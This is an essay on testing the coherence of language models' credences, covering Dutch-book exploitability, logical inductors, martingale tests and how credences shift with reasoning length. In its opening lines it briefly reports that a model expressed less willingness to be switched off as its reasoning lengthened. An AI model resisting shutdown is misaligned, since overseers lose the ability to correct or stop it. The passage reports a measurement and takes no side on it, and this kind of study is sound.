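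They also asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether it was willing to be switched off. The share of answers expressing willingness fell from 60% to 47% as reasoning lengthened. It is unclear whether there is a fact about the model's willingness, but anyone who uses a model's answers to learn about the model needs to report how much reasoning preceded them.

Training can remove some of these declines. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Before training, its performance collapsed when it reasoned for longer. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, left performance erratic. Rewarding good reasoning as well made accuracy rise steadily with reasoning length, to 76.5%. With an added penalty for overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% after only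 35 to 40 tokens.

### Reasoning about facts in the weights

A multiplication question contains everything the model needs except the method. For many other questions, the model has to recall the premises from its weights before it can reason from them. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, studied this by training Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts it could not have seen before. Some had the form "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", but with made-up words instead of real ones. They then asked the model about consequences that the training documents didn't state, such as "dogs are warm-blooded".

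The model was given a few examples of useful reasoning, in which it recalls related facts and checks candidate answers, and was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On these two-premise deductions, it did about as well as a model that had all the training documents in its prompt. It also did well on a second set of facts not used in the reinforcement learning. The same kind of reinforcement learning helped much less when a model couldn't write any reasoning, so the improvement depended on computation at inference as well as on the new weights.

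Reversing a fact was much harder. In one experiment, the model learned to go from the names of fictional celebrities to their descriptions, then had to supply a name from a description. A model that answered without reasoning failed even with 16 attempts. The reasoning model did better by working through names it remembered and recalling each description. In one successful run, it rejected a hoverboard racer and the architect of a floating city before finding the free-diver who had swum with the Kraken. But it often made mistakes when checking names or never thought of the right one, and it did much worse than a model with the documents in its prompt.

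The network's credence in the right name would presumably stay near zero until that name came up, then jump. The network would be behaving more like the simple reasoner that gives every sentence a credence of zero until it finds a proof than like a logical inductor, which can anticipate a proof. There were only 120 names, so an exhaustive search would be quite short. The fact is in the weights at every budget, but how much reasoning the network needs to reach it depends on which way round the question is asked.

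### What a falling curve shows

Several of these findings fit a rising credence curve. Reasoning improves accuracy on competition problems and on deductions from stored facts, and it usually improves a reasoning model's calibration on factual questions. There is less evidence that credences settle. Greenblatt's comparison covers only two amounts of reasoning, and averages over many questions can improve smoothly while the credence in a single claim goes up and down, as it did for Cleisthenes.

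The declines are compatible with indexing credences by budget, because a model has one credence at 50 tokens and another at 500, whichever is higher. They are also compatible with the logical induction criterion, which allows bad credences on any finite number of days. For the same reason, a rising curve is no evidence that a model satisfies the criterion.

The declines show what a network loses by getting no feedback during inference. A simple counting question surrounded by irrelevant statistics is easy to recognise, so if long reasoning keeps making the answers worse, a trader could profit by betting on the answers from short reasoning. After enough such questions, an inductor would have to correct its prices. A network with fixed weights will keep making the same mistake until someone retrains it, as the audio researchers did.

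The fruit questions also show a problem with requiring credence to stay high at every larger budget. If Opus 4 says "2" at once but loses confidence in it after thousands of tokens about probability, the definition implausibly implies that the model didn't know at the start how many fruits there were. Setting a lower maximum budget would avoid this, and is reasonable if nobody will let the model reason for that long. Dropping the requirement altogether would go too far, because first guesses that the model later abandons would again count as knowledge.

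## Testing whether credences at one budget are coherent

The logical induction criterion applies to an endless sequence of credences, so a network's credences at 50 tokens can't fail it on their own. To test the credences at a single budget, we can limit a trader's stake and calculate the trader's guaranteed profit. Dragonevskiy proposes a test of this kind as a definition of what a language model understands, and Andrews and Sarkar use one to compare models' forecasts.

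### The largest guaranteed profit

Suppose a model assigns credence 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation. A trader sells the model one share in each for a total of $1.20, where a share pays $1.00 if its statement is true. Exactly one of the two is true, so the trader pays out $1.00 and keeps $0.20. If each share bought or sold counts as one unit of stake, the profit is $0.10 per unit. Dividing by stake prevents the trader from doubling the figure just by doubling the bets.

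In general, let q_i be the credence in claim i, and let x_i be the number of shares in it that the trader buys, with a negative number for a sale. In each world w, let w_i be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Exploitability is then

max over x, with |x_1| + … + |x_n| ≤ 1, of (min over w of Σ x_i (w_i − q_i)).

The minimum is there because the profit has to be certain, whichever world is the real one.

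Credences are coherent if some probability distribution over the worlds would produce them. Exploitability always equals the distance from the credences to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change that any one credence needs. For example, the nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6 and 0.4, which requires changing each credence by 0.1. The result is older than language models, and Dragonevskiy gives a short proof.

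The proof uses a game between a trader, who chooses the bets x_i, and an opponent, who chooses a probability distribution over the worlds. That distribution gives claim i some probability m_i, so the trader's expected profit is Σ x_i (m_i − q_i). If the trader moves first, the opponent does best by putting all the probability on the world where those bets do worst, so the trader gets the guaranteed profit. If the opponent moves first, the trader stakes everything on the claim with the largest gap between m_i and q_i, and earns that gap. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, which gives the nearest coherent credences. By the minimax theorem, the trader's expected profit is the same whoever moves first, so the guaranteed profit equals the distance.

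The result depends on which worlds the tester admits. If every world had to obey arithmetic, there would be only one way to label the claims about 4,837 × 6,291 true or false. Any credence below 1 in the correct digit would then give a trader a certain profit, so passing the test would require logical omniscience. Dragonevskiy instead defines the worlds by a list of inference rules. If the only rule is that exactly one of the ten digit claims is true, ten credences of 0.1 are coherent. Ten credences of 0.15 are not, because a trader can sell one share in each claim for a total of $1.50 and pay out only $1.00, a profit of $0.05 per share. The list of rules has the same role as a logical inductor's list of proved sentences, except that the tester chooses it.

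### Traders limited to a few claims

Even with simple rules, a large set of credences is hard to check for coherence. A hundred claims can have 2^100 labellings, more than 10^30. Shortcuts exist for some sets, but deciding in general whether credences are coherent is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve every case of such a problem.

Dragonevskiy therefore considers traders who can combine at most k claims, linked by one of the rules. With k = 2, a trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two wordings. With k = 3, it can also bet on two claims and their conjunction, or on a chain such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". A hundred claims contain 161,700 groups of three, and there are at most eight ways to label the claims in each group true or false, so a computer can check them all.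 For any fixed k, the work grows at most polynomially with the number of claims. Dragonevskiy limits how many claims traders can combine, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues limited their traders' running time.

Traders limited to a few claims miss some errors. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.5 to each of three claims: that the thousands digit is from 0 to 2, from 3 to 5, and from 6 to 9. Any two of these credences are compatible, since the two claims can't both be true and their credences add up to 1. A trader limited to two claims therefore can't guarantee a profit. A trader who can use all three sells one share in each for a total of $1.50 and owes $1.00, for a profit of $0.50, or about $0.17 per share. Exploitability never falls as k, the number of claims a trader can use, increases, so a low figure means little without k, the list of rules and the inference budget.

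### What the test finds in small models

Dragonevskiy tested three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. The results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use. The test used 600 groups of linked claims, some about invented objects and others about real capitals, mountains, rivers and people's ages. Each credence came from the probabilities of the first answer token, with no written reasoning, so the budget was close to a single forward pass.

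Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median exploitability was below 0.05 in every model, and it was. But the median combined several kinds of bet, and the results were different when each kind was examined separately. A model that answers "yes" to everything passes every kind except the bets on negation, because it gives equal credences to two wordings of the same claim, and its credence in a conjunction fits its credences in the parts.

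| Exploitability | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All main kinds of bet (median) | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Claim and negation, Russian yes/no (median) | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
| Claim and negation, English true/false (median) | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Same claim in both formats (mean) | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |

The worst possible score on these two-claim bets is 0.5. A median of 0.472 means that the smallest model typically gave a claim and its negation credences both close to 1 or both close to 0. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books for this reason. For bets across formats, the profit is half the difference between the two credences. At 1.5 billion parameters, changing the format changed the model's credence by more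 than 0.5 for a quarter of the claims, which gave a profit above 0.25 on each.

The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and about who was older, but its median exploitability was 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. Dragonevskiy takes this to mean that the model's answers are unstable where its knowledge is weak. Its overall median was low, but a later analysis found that nearly all its credences were close to 0 or 1, whatever kind of claim it was judging, so some of the apparent gain in coherence with size may just be overconfidence. SmolLM3, by contrast, was much surer about real things than about invented ones.

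The read-out can also cause errors that look like incoherent beliefs. In Dragonevskiy's first run, one of the answer letters matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the model's answers. The bets across formats exposed the mistake, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run.

### Perfect prediction and incoherent credences

Dragonevskiy also proves that a trader can exploit even a perfect next-token predictor across contexts. In the example of two authors who disagree about a claim φ, the predictor's credence in φ is 0.7 in one author's style and 0.3 in the other's. A trader can sell it a share in φ in the first style and buy one back in the second. The shares cancel, so the trader keeps 0.40 whether or not φ is true, or 0.20 per unit of stake. In general, if the credences are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the pair of trades earns ρ.

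The predictor is coherent within each style. It gives φ 0.7 and its negation 0.3 in the first, and φ 0.3 and its negation 0.7 in the second. The gap appears only between styles, and ordinary training never compares a model's credences in the same claim in two contexts, so a model can reach the best possible training score while still having this gap.

Dragonevskiy lets the trader bet only across wordings that the people deploying the model have declared equivalent, such as the same question about a mountain's height in Russian and in English. This restriction is in reply to the objection that the predictor's credences should differ between wordings, since style is evidence about the author.

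The reply works for a model that answers questions for the public. It also means that the credences are at fault only relative to someone's decision about which questions are the same. With one fixed read-out, the perfect predictor has a coherent set of credences, so the theorem doesn't show that such a model lacks a definite state of belief at a given budget. It is also unclear whether this mechanism explains the gaps in the small models. As Dragonevskiy says, noticing a matching pattern afterwards doesn't test the theorem. The two formats were also in different languages, so a weaker grasp of Russian could account for some of the difference.

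### Training against a trader

A developer can add a trader during training to correct a network, although the network has none during inference. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on factual questions and penalised it for the profit that the best two-claim trader could make. Median exploitability on negations of new claims was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on the questions alone.

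In two of the first four runs, the model achieved this coherence by sacrificing accuracy, and it did no better than chance at questions that required following a chain of comparisons. The collapsed models either gave every claim a credence of 0.5 or gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but not with the facts, and the trader can't profit from either.

The next version added a penalty based on the Brier score for claims whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs avoided collapse, and one of the other two narrowly missed the required accuracy. To separate the effects of the two penalties, Dragonevskiy also trained models with the truth penalty alone. It reduced negation exploitability from 0.282 to 0.118, which makes sense because it pushes true claims towards 1 and their negations towards 0. But it did not reduce the gap between formats, which was 0.137 with the penalty and 0.116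 without. Adding the trader reduced negation exploitability to 0.0015 and the gap between formats to 0.041, while accuracy on new facts stayed at about 85%.

Dragonevskiy had predicted that training against two-claim traders would help with new pairs of claims but not with patterns that link three. That was only partly right. Coherence about conjunctions did not improve in the first experiment, but in the second the models became more coherent about chains of comparisons in all ten runs, although no trader had bet on such chains in training.

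The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. At 7 billion parameters, with settings copied from the smaller model, one run in four collapsed on factual questions. None of four further runs with a weaker trader penalty or a stronger truth penalty collapsed.

In these experiments the trader already knew which claims were linked. Ordinary text has no such list, so Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to find profitable bets among real and fake ones without being told which were which. The network learned to put 75% of its stake on the real ones, up from about half. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* (Matta, Naphade and Zou) describes a similar method that penalises models for exploitability on four types of linked questions. This method improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did, including on questions unlike those used in training.

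### Forecasts from larger models

Andrews and Sarkar measured the same quantity in 15 models, including some of the strongest of mid-2026. They divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked for the probabilities of 14 events built from those ranges, each in a separate session. In one case a model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one happening, although the first two add up to 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a share in each of the first two events and sells a third of a share in the last is guaranteed a profit of 1.1 cents. Average profits ranged from 0.002 per unit for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B did worse when the events linked two stocks or several days.

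Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced GPT-OSS-120B's exploitability to roughly what rounding alone would cause. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found something similar with questions about politics, technology and films. When they asked linked questions in separate chats, a trader could exploit the answers in more than half of 30 scenarios for almost every model and type of link. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Google's smaller Gemma 4.

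Separate runs are a harder test of coherence than shared working, where a model that has just written 0.7 for a claim needs only subtraction to write 0.3 for its negation. Coherence within a conversation may therefore show that the model can keep its written answers consistent, but provide little evidence about whether they came from one stable view.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten kinds of link between forecasts, such as negation, implication and conditional probability, and scored inconsistencies by the profit a trader could make from them. They accepted errors up to the equivalent of giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, exceeded that limit on 58% of the negation pairs taken from forecasting websites. They then tried to repair a weaker model's forecasts by generating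 linked questions and adjusting the answers to values that no trader could exploit. The forecasts became more consistent on the links used for the repair, but not reliably on other links, and their accuracy did not reliably improve.

Moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones always improves their average Brier score, if "nearest" means the smallest total squared change. Suppose the credences in a claim and its negation move from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4. If the claim is true, the average score falls from (0.3² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.17 to 0.16, and if it is false, from 0.37 to 0.36. But the guarantee covers only the pair as a whole. If the claim is true, the credence in it has moved away from the truth, from 0.7 to 0.6, so the correction can leave someone who cares about only one of the questions worse off.

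In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of correction on forecasts by a version of GPT-5.1 that could search the news. Moving each group of forecasts to consistent values removed every inconsistency they measured but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. For comparison, they trained a small model to read the reasoning behind all the forecasts in a group and revise them together. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3%, or by only 2.7% when they withheld the reasoning. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from the information in the reasoning, and little from coherence itself.

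### Does longer reasoning make credences more coherent?

Nobody seems to have measured exploitability while raising a model's reasoning budget in set steps, which is what a table of credences at each budget needs. The closest study is *Latent Coherence*, by Potash (2026), which tested seven current models on the law of total probability. In one item, a model reads reports about whether a textile plant will close and estimates how likely it is that one of the news sources is careful. With correct credences of 0.258 that the source is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if it is, and 0.374 if it isn't, the overall chance of closure must be

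0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each number in a separate call and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. They used only 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent models used between 4,400 and 7,200. Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of the possible explanations added up to 1. This fits the idea that a model can avoid losing to small traders but still lose to larger ones.

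Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning length, since the models also differ in training. Potash therefore put the same questions to each model in three wordings, and found that answers were no more or less coherent with the wording that drew more reasoning. This is better evidence, but it covers only differences in length that arose by chance, so we can't infer from it what would happen if someone cut the reasoning off at 50 tokens and then at 5,000.

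Other studies only compare models with and without reasoning. Filbry and colleagues gave models the results of experiments on invented proteins and asked how likely each protein type was. The models' answers were far from what Bayes' theorem requires when they did not reason, but almost exact on the simpler problems when they did. This experiment compared credences with the correct answers and did not test for guaranteed profits. Matta and colleagues report that chain-of-thought reasoning made confidence estimates more useful but did not restore their coherence.

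Exploitability could easily rise before it falls as the budget grows. Suppose a model with no reasoning gives 0.1 to each possible thousands digit of 4,837 × 6,291, which is coherent. With 500 tokens and a separate run for each question, the run on "is it 9?" might multiply correctly and end with a credence of 0.9. The run on "is it 8?" might drop the carry in the thousands column, get 18 instead of 19, and also end with 0.9. A trader could sell both claims for $1.80 and owe at most $1.00, a profit of at least $0.40 per claim. The extra reasoning would have made the model more confident and more exploitable, even though its credence in the right digit rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

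### Coherent credences that are false or empty

A model that gave a credence of 1 to the thousands digit being 4, and 0 to every other digit, would be coherent under the rule that exactly one digit is correct. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point about a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. At the other extreme, Paleka and colleagues note that answering 0.5 to everything passes their tests for negation and rewording. Both ways of passing coherence tests appeared in the collapsed runs of Dragonevskiy's first training experiment.

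A logical inductor couldn't keep such credences forever, because traders would keep profiting as proofs settled claims. The finite test settles no claims and counts only profits that are certain in every admitted world, so a trader who has done the multiplication and knows that the digit is 9 can't use that knowledge. Measuring the accuracy of the credences requires scoring them against known answers, as with the random sample of products and the Brier score.

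Coherence and accuracy often go together. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rankings by exploitability and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Within each of the models that Potash tested, the less coherent answers tended to be further from the truth. Exploitability is therefore a useful warning sign when nobody knows the answers. But the correlation may not hold after training against the trader, because a model can learn to avoid exploitation without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues warn of this, and their repaired forecasts show how consistency can improve without accuracy improving.

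Dragonevskiy concludes that coherence is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. It is clearly not sufficient, but calling it necessary is too strict if that means perfect coherence across all of a model's credences. Incoherent credences about rivers shouldn't stop a model from knowing the last digit of a product. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also allows that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fully obey the probability rules.

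A local version of the condition is more plausible. We could require a credence of at least 1 − e in the claim, and also that traders betting on it and a few closely linked claims make at most a small profit d per unit. The credence in the claim's negation could then be at most e + 2d. With e = 0.05 and d = 0.01, a model that knows the thousands digit is 9 could have a credence of at most 0.07 that it is not 9.

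## Whether early credences anticipate later ones

A reasoner can have beliefs about what it will believe after more thought, so its credences at different budgets can be consistent or inconsistent with each other. A logical inductor has such beliefs because its formal language can describe the inductor's own algorithm. It can assign a credence to the sentence "the credence in φ on day 500 is above 0.7" as it does to any other. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about these credences, two of which relate an inductor's credences on one day to those on a later day. If something similar were true of networks, a network's credence at a small budget would carry information about its credences at larger ones.

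### What an inductor believes about its own prices

The introspection theorem is about present credences. Suppose an efficient program writes out sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, and let a and b be two fractions. For large n,

if a < P_n(φ_n) < b, then P_n("a < P_n(φ_n) < b") is close to 1.

A logical inductor learns to be right about what its own credences are. If P_n(φ_n) lies outside the range from a to b, the inductor's credence that it lies inside is close to 0. The theorem does not cover values very near a or b, within a margin that can shrink to zero as n grows.

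The borderline cases matter for sentences that refer to themselves. Let χ_n be the sentence "the credence in this sentence on day n is below 0.8". Without the continuity rule for traders' orders, sentences like this would let a trader exploit any market. With the rule in place, the paradox resistance theorem gives

P_n(χ_n) → 0.8 as n grows,

and the same goes for any other threshold between 0 and 1. The price ends up so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner, who asks how likely you are to have a credence below 80% in this very claim at ten tomorrow morning. Growing confident of either answer gives you a reason to doubt it.

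### Expecting to change one's mind

To describe beliefs about later credences, the theory needs an expectation, or average. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the inductor's expectation on day n is

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n − 1)/n")].

If the inductor is certain on day 10 that X is 0.6, the first six credences in the brackets are 1 and the other four are 0, which gives 0.6.

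Now let f(n) be some day after day n, such as day 2n. The theorem called no expected net update is

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)") → 0 as n grows.

Today's credence tends to equal today's expectation of the later credence. Suppose instead that a share in φ_n costs 60 cents, while the inductor's expectation of its later price is 78 cents. A trader could buy the share and sell, for 78 cents, a promise to pay whatever the later price turns out to be. On the later day, the trader would sell the share for exactly the amount owed on the promise and keep 18 cents.

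Ordinary probability theory has the same rule for evidence from outside. A detective who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will prove Miss Scarlet guilty should already think she is guilty. The inductor's version also covers changes of mind that come only from thinking longer.

The self-trust theorem is about what the inductor would believe if it learned its later credence. Roughly,

E_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least p.

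If an inductor learned that its later credence in a claim would be above 0.95, its current credence would become at least about 0.95, even if the claim had seemed unlikely before. The exact theorem uses a gradual cutoff instead of a sharp one, again because of self-reference. If φ is the sentence "the later credence in this sentence is below 0.5", then an inductor that learns its later credence in φ is 0.5 or more can conclude that φ is false, so it should not adopt that later credence.

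### What the rule would do for a network

Suppose a model's credence in some claim is 0.6 after 50 reasoning tokens, and we let it continue to 500 tokens many times. If half the runs end at 0.9 and half at 0.3, the mean is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6,

so the extra reasoning changes the credence in every run but not on average. If eight runs in ten end at 0.9, the mean is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Anyone who knew this could have predicted a rise of 0.18, and a model that expected it should have started at 0.78.

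A martingale is a sequence whose expected later value always equals its present value. If a network's credences formed a martingale, a standard inequality would limit how often high credences later fell. For a martingale between 0 and 1 with current value c, the chance of ever falling to d or below is at most (1 − c)/(1 − d). A claim with a credence of 0.98 at the small budget would therefore have at most a 0.02/0.5, or 4%, chance of falling to 0.5 or lower at any larger budget. Budget-relative knowledge requires a credence to stay high as the budget grows, so an experimenter could use short runs to estimate how often credences would fail this requirement in long ones.

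### An expected average and an actual one

The theorem is about the reasoner's own expectation of its later credence. Experiments measure the actual average of later credences, which can be very different from that expectation.

Take the claim that the thousands digit of 4,837 × 6,291 is 9. A model might give it 0.1 with no working and 0.98 after 500 tokens, in every run. The average has risen by 0.88, but the model has done nothing wrong. Before multiplying, it could reasonably expect to end up with 0.98 in the right digit and about 0.002 in each of the others, without knowing which digit was right. Its expected later credence in the 9 is then

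0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.1 (rounded),

the same as its present one. The model can know that it will soon know the digit and still have no idea what the digit is.

To test the property fairly, we therefore have to average over many claims that look alike at the small budget. In this example, the later credences still average 0.1 across all ten possible digits. Inductors eventually do well on this kind of test because recurring unbiasedness also holds for their expectations of later prices. If we efficiently select sentences, such as all those priced above 80 cents, their average later rise therefore cannot stay above any fixed margin forever. But this result applies to a list of claims, so we can't substitute repeated runs on one claim.

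### Predictable changes during reasoning

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, a paper at the NeurIPS conference, looked for predictable changes across many questions. They had GPT-4o read each step of a model's reasoning and rate the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. They then fitted the line

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error,

and took the estimate of β₁ as the score. The martingale property implies a score of zero. A positive score means that higher beliefs tend to rise more, or fall less, than lower ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

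For example, suppose the score is 0.1 and beliefs of 0.5 don't move on average. A belief's distance from 0.5 then grows by a tenth at each step, so a belief of 0.8 rises to 0.83 after one step and to about 0.98 after five.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. Each model worked with no system prompt, with one that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told it to favor its prior belief. With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. They report 0.086 for paper decisions, but that figure seems to ignore the minus signs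 on the three negative scores. Including the signs lowers the average to 0.057.

Asking for critical thinking barely helped, with an average score of 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 without it. Debate between two copies of a model gave less consistent results. On forecasts, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

Random errors in the ratings are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o rates a belief too high by mistake, its next rating will tend to be lower, which pushes the score down. A more serious worry is that the ratings measure what a model has written so far. A model that holds a firm view throughout may state it mildly at first and then more emphatically, so GPT-4o would record a belief moving away from the middle when the belief hadn't changed. He et al. found that the ratings correlated with two people's at 0.88 and 0.72,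 but those people were reading the same text. The score can also miss real violations. If every belief rose by 0.05 at each step, the changes would be predictable, but the slope of the line would be zero.

Forecasts were less accurate when scores were further from zero. Combinations with a score near zero had Brier scores slightly better than 0.25, the result of answering 0.5 to every question, while those with a score around 0.04 had Brier scores worse than 0.25. He and colleagues did not establish the same link for paper decisions, and they suggest that acceptance is a noisy measure of the right answer. They interpret the forecasting result as evidence that entrenchment causes errors. That may be true, but the comparison is between different models and prompts, and whatever makes a model forecast badly may also make it entrenched.

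### Giving the same answer again and again

Older work tests the martingale property on sequences of examples or answers. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) asked whether models learn from examples in a prompt as Bayes' theorem requires. Their summary of the work, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reports violations of the martingale property in three experiments and concludes that the models do not learn this way.

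Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, a paper at the ICML conference, point out that those tasks were artificial, and they turned to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question over and over in one text, with one answer per line, and recorded its exact probability for each option before every answer. If A_1, …, A_n are the answers so far and θ_n is the list of probabilities for the next one, the martingale property is

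E[θ_(n+k) | A_1, …, A_n] = θ_n for every k.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then levelled off. The earlier answers can't explain this shift. If we average the probabilities for the sixth answer over every possible set of five earlier ones, we get the probabilities the model gives the sixth answer from the prompt alone. A drift therefore means that the model, given only the prompt, assigns different probabilities to its first and sixth answers.

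Kim and colleagues reduced the drift both by putting five "seed" answers, drawn from separate ordinary runs, into the prompt and by training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. They describe the settled probabilities as the model's "true" belief, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B makes this hard to accept.

| How the researchers obtained the answer | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
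|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% |

Without seeds, the probabilities settled on much worse answers than the model gave when asked once. Combining the training with five seeds reduced the calibration error on CommonsenseQA to 0.067, from 0.107 for a direct question. But reducing the drift did not always improve calibration. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also has the martingale property, and Kim and colleagues conclude that the property is necessary but not sufficient for valid Bayesian inference.

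*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., ACL 2026) compared models' beliefs before and after text was added to the context. Models can look inconsistent simply because they make mistakes at a task, so the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions in which any option is correct. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics did, although models trained this way also made more logical errors. The consistency measured here seems to differ from the martingale property, which allows a belief to change a great deal in any one run.

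### Models that forecast their own answers

None of these experiments asked a model what it expected to believe later. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did, which makes their test the closest to Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem. They used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options, on which three other models disagreed. For each dilemma they collected three sets of probabilities:

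- the model's immediate, or "gut", answer
- its forecast, also made without written reasoning, of the probabilities it would give after reasoning step by step
- the average of what it actually gave over ten runs with reasoning.

GPT 5.2's forecasts were much closer to the actual averages than its gut answers were, so it fails the standard of no expected net update. If a model can predict without reasoning that it will reach a different credence, a logical inductor in its place would already hold that credence. The gut answer also understates what the model can report at that budget, since asking for a forecast elicits more information.

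The model's forecasts may have scored better only because it hedged more when asked for a forecast. Naphade and colleagues measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises probabilities near 0 or 1 that turn out to be wrong. A model that hedged more would therefore score better even if its forecasts contained no information about its own reasoning. Comparing the forecasts with gut answers moved a fixed distance towards 0.5 would help settle this.

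Naphade and colleagues also found that models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports the opposite. When models saw the exact questions in an evaluation and predicted how often they would behave in a certain way, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with their actual behavior. When they instead saw records of their past behavior, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.28 when Claude Sonnet 4 predicted their behavior from the same records. The tasks differ, so both findings could be right, but together they give little reason to assume that a model has special access to what it will later say.

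Some information about later answers exists early on, whether or not the model can report it. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that probes on the first few reasoning tokens predict whether the solution will be right. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) distinguishes this from predicting which answer the model will give, since a model can commit early to a wrong answer.

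In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied early commitment in EF-32B, a model trained to forecast world events from news articles. They inserted an empty block of reasoning to make the model answer immediately, then compared that answer with the ones it gave after reasoning. The immediate answer matched the most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

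Reasoning also raised the probability of the leading answer on about two-thirds of the questions. This can be consistent with the martingale property, because larger falls on the other questions can offset the rises. For example, if a credence of 0.6 rises to 0.75 on two questions in three and falls to 0.3 on the third, the average is still 0.6. The model's stated confidence hardly changed, so on average it came close to satisfying the property. It could do so without being accurate, because a confidence that never changes satisfies the property whatever its value.

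### Confidence before and after solving

Researchers can also ask a model how likely it is to get a question right, before and after it tries. *CALIBER* (2026) treats these as two different probabilities:

P(correct | question) and P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

A coherent reasoner's confidence before solving a problem should equal the confidence it expects to have afterwards. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, collected confidence ratings from before and after solving from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.29 before solving to 0.21 after. The chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 61% to 77%.

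We should expect any useful work to separate right answers from wrong ones better, because the model has found something out. A fall in calibration error is more suspicious. If a model's later confidence were perfectly calibrated, and its early confidence were the average of the values the later confidence might take, the early confidence would also be calibrated, only less informative. An early error of 0.29 therefore suggests that the models were misjudging their chances in a way they could have corrected without solving any problems.

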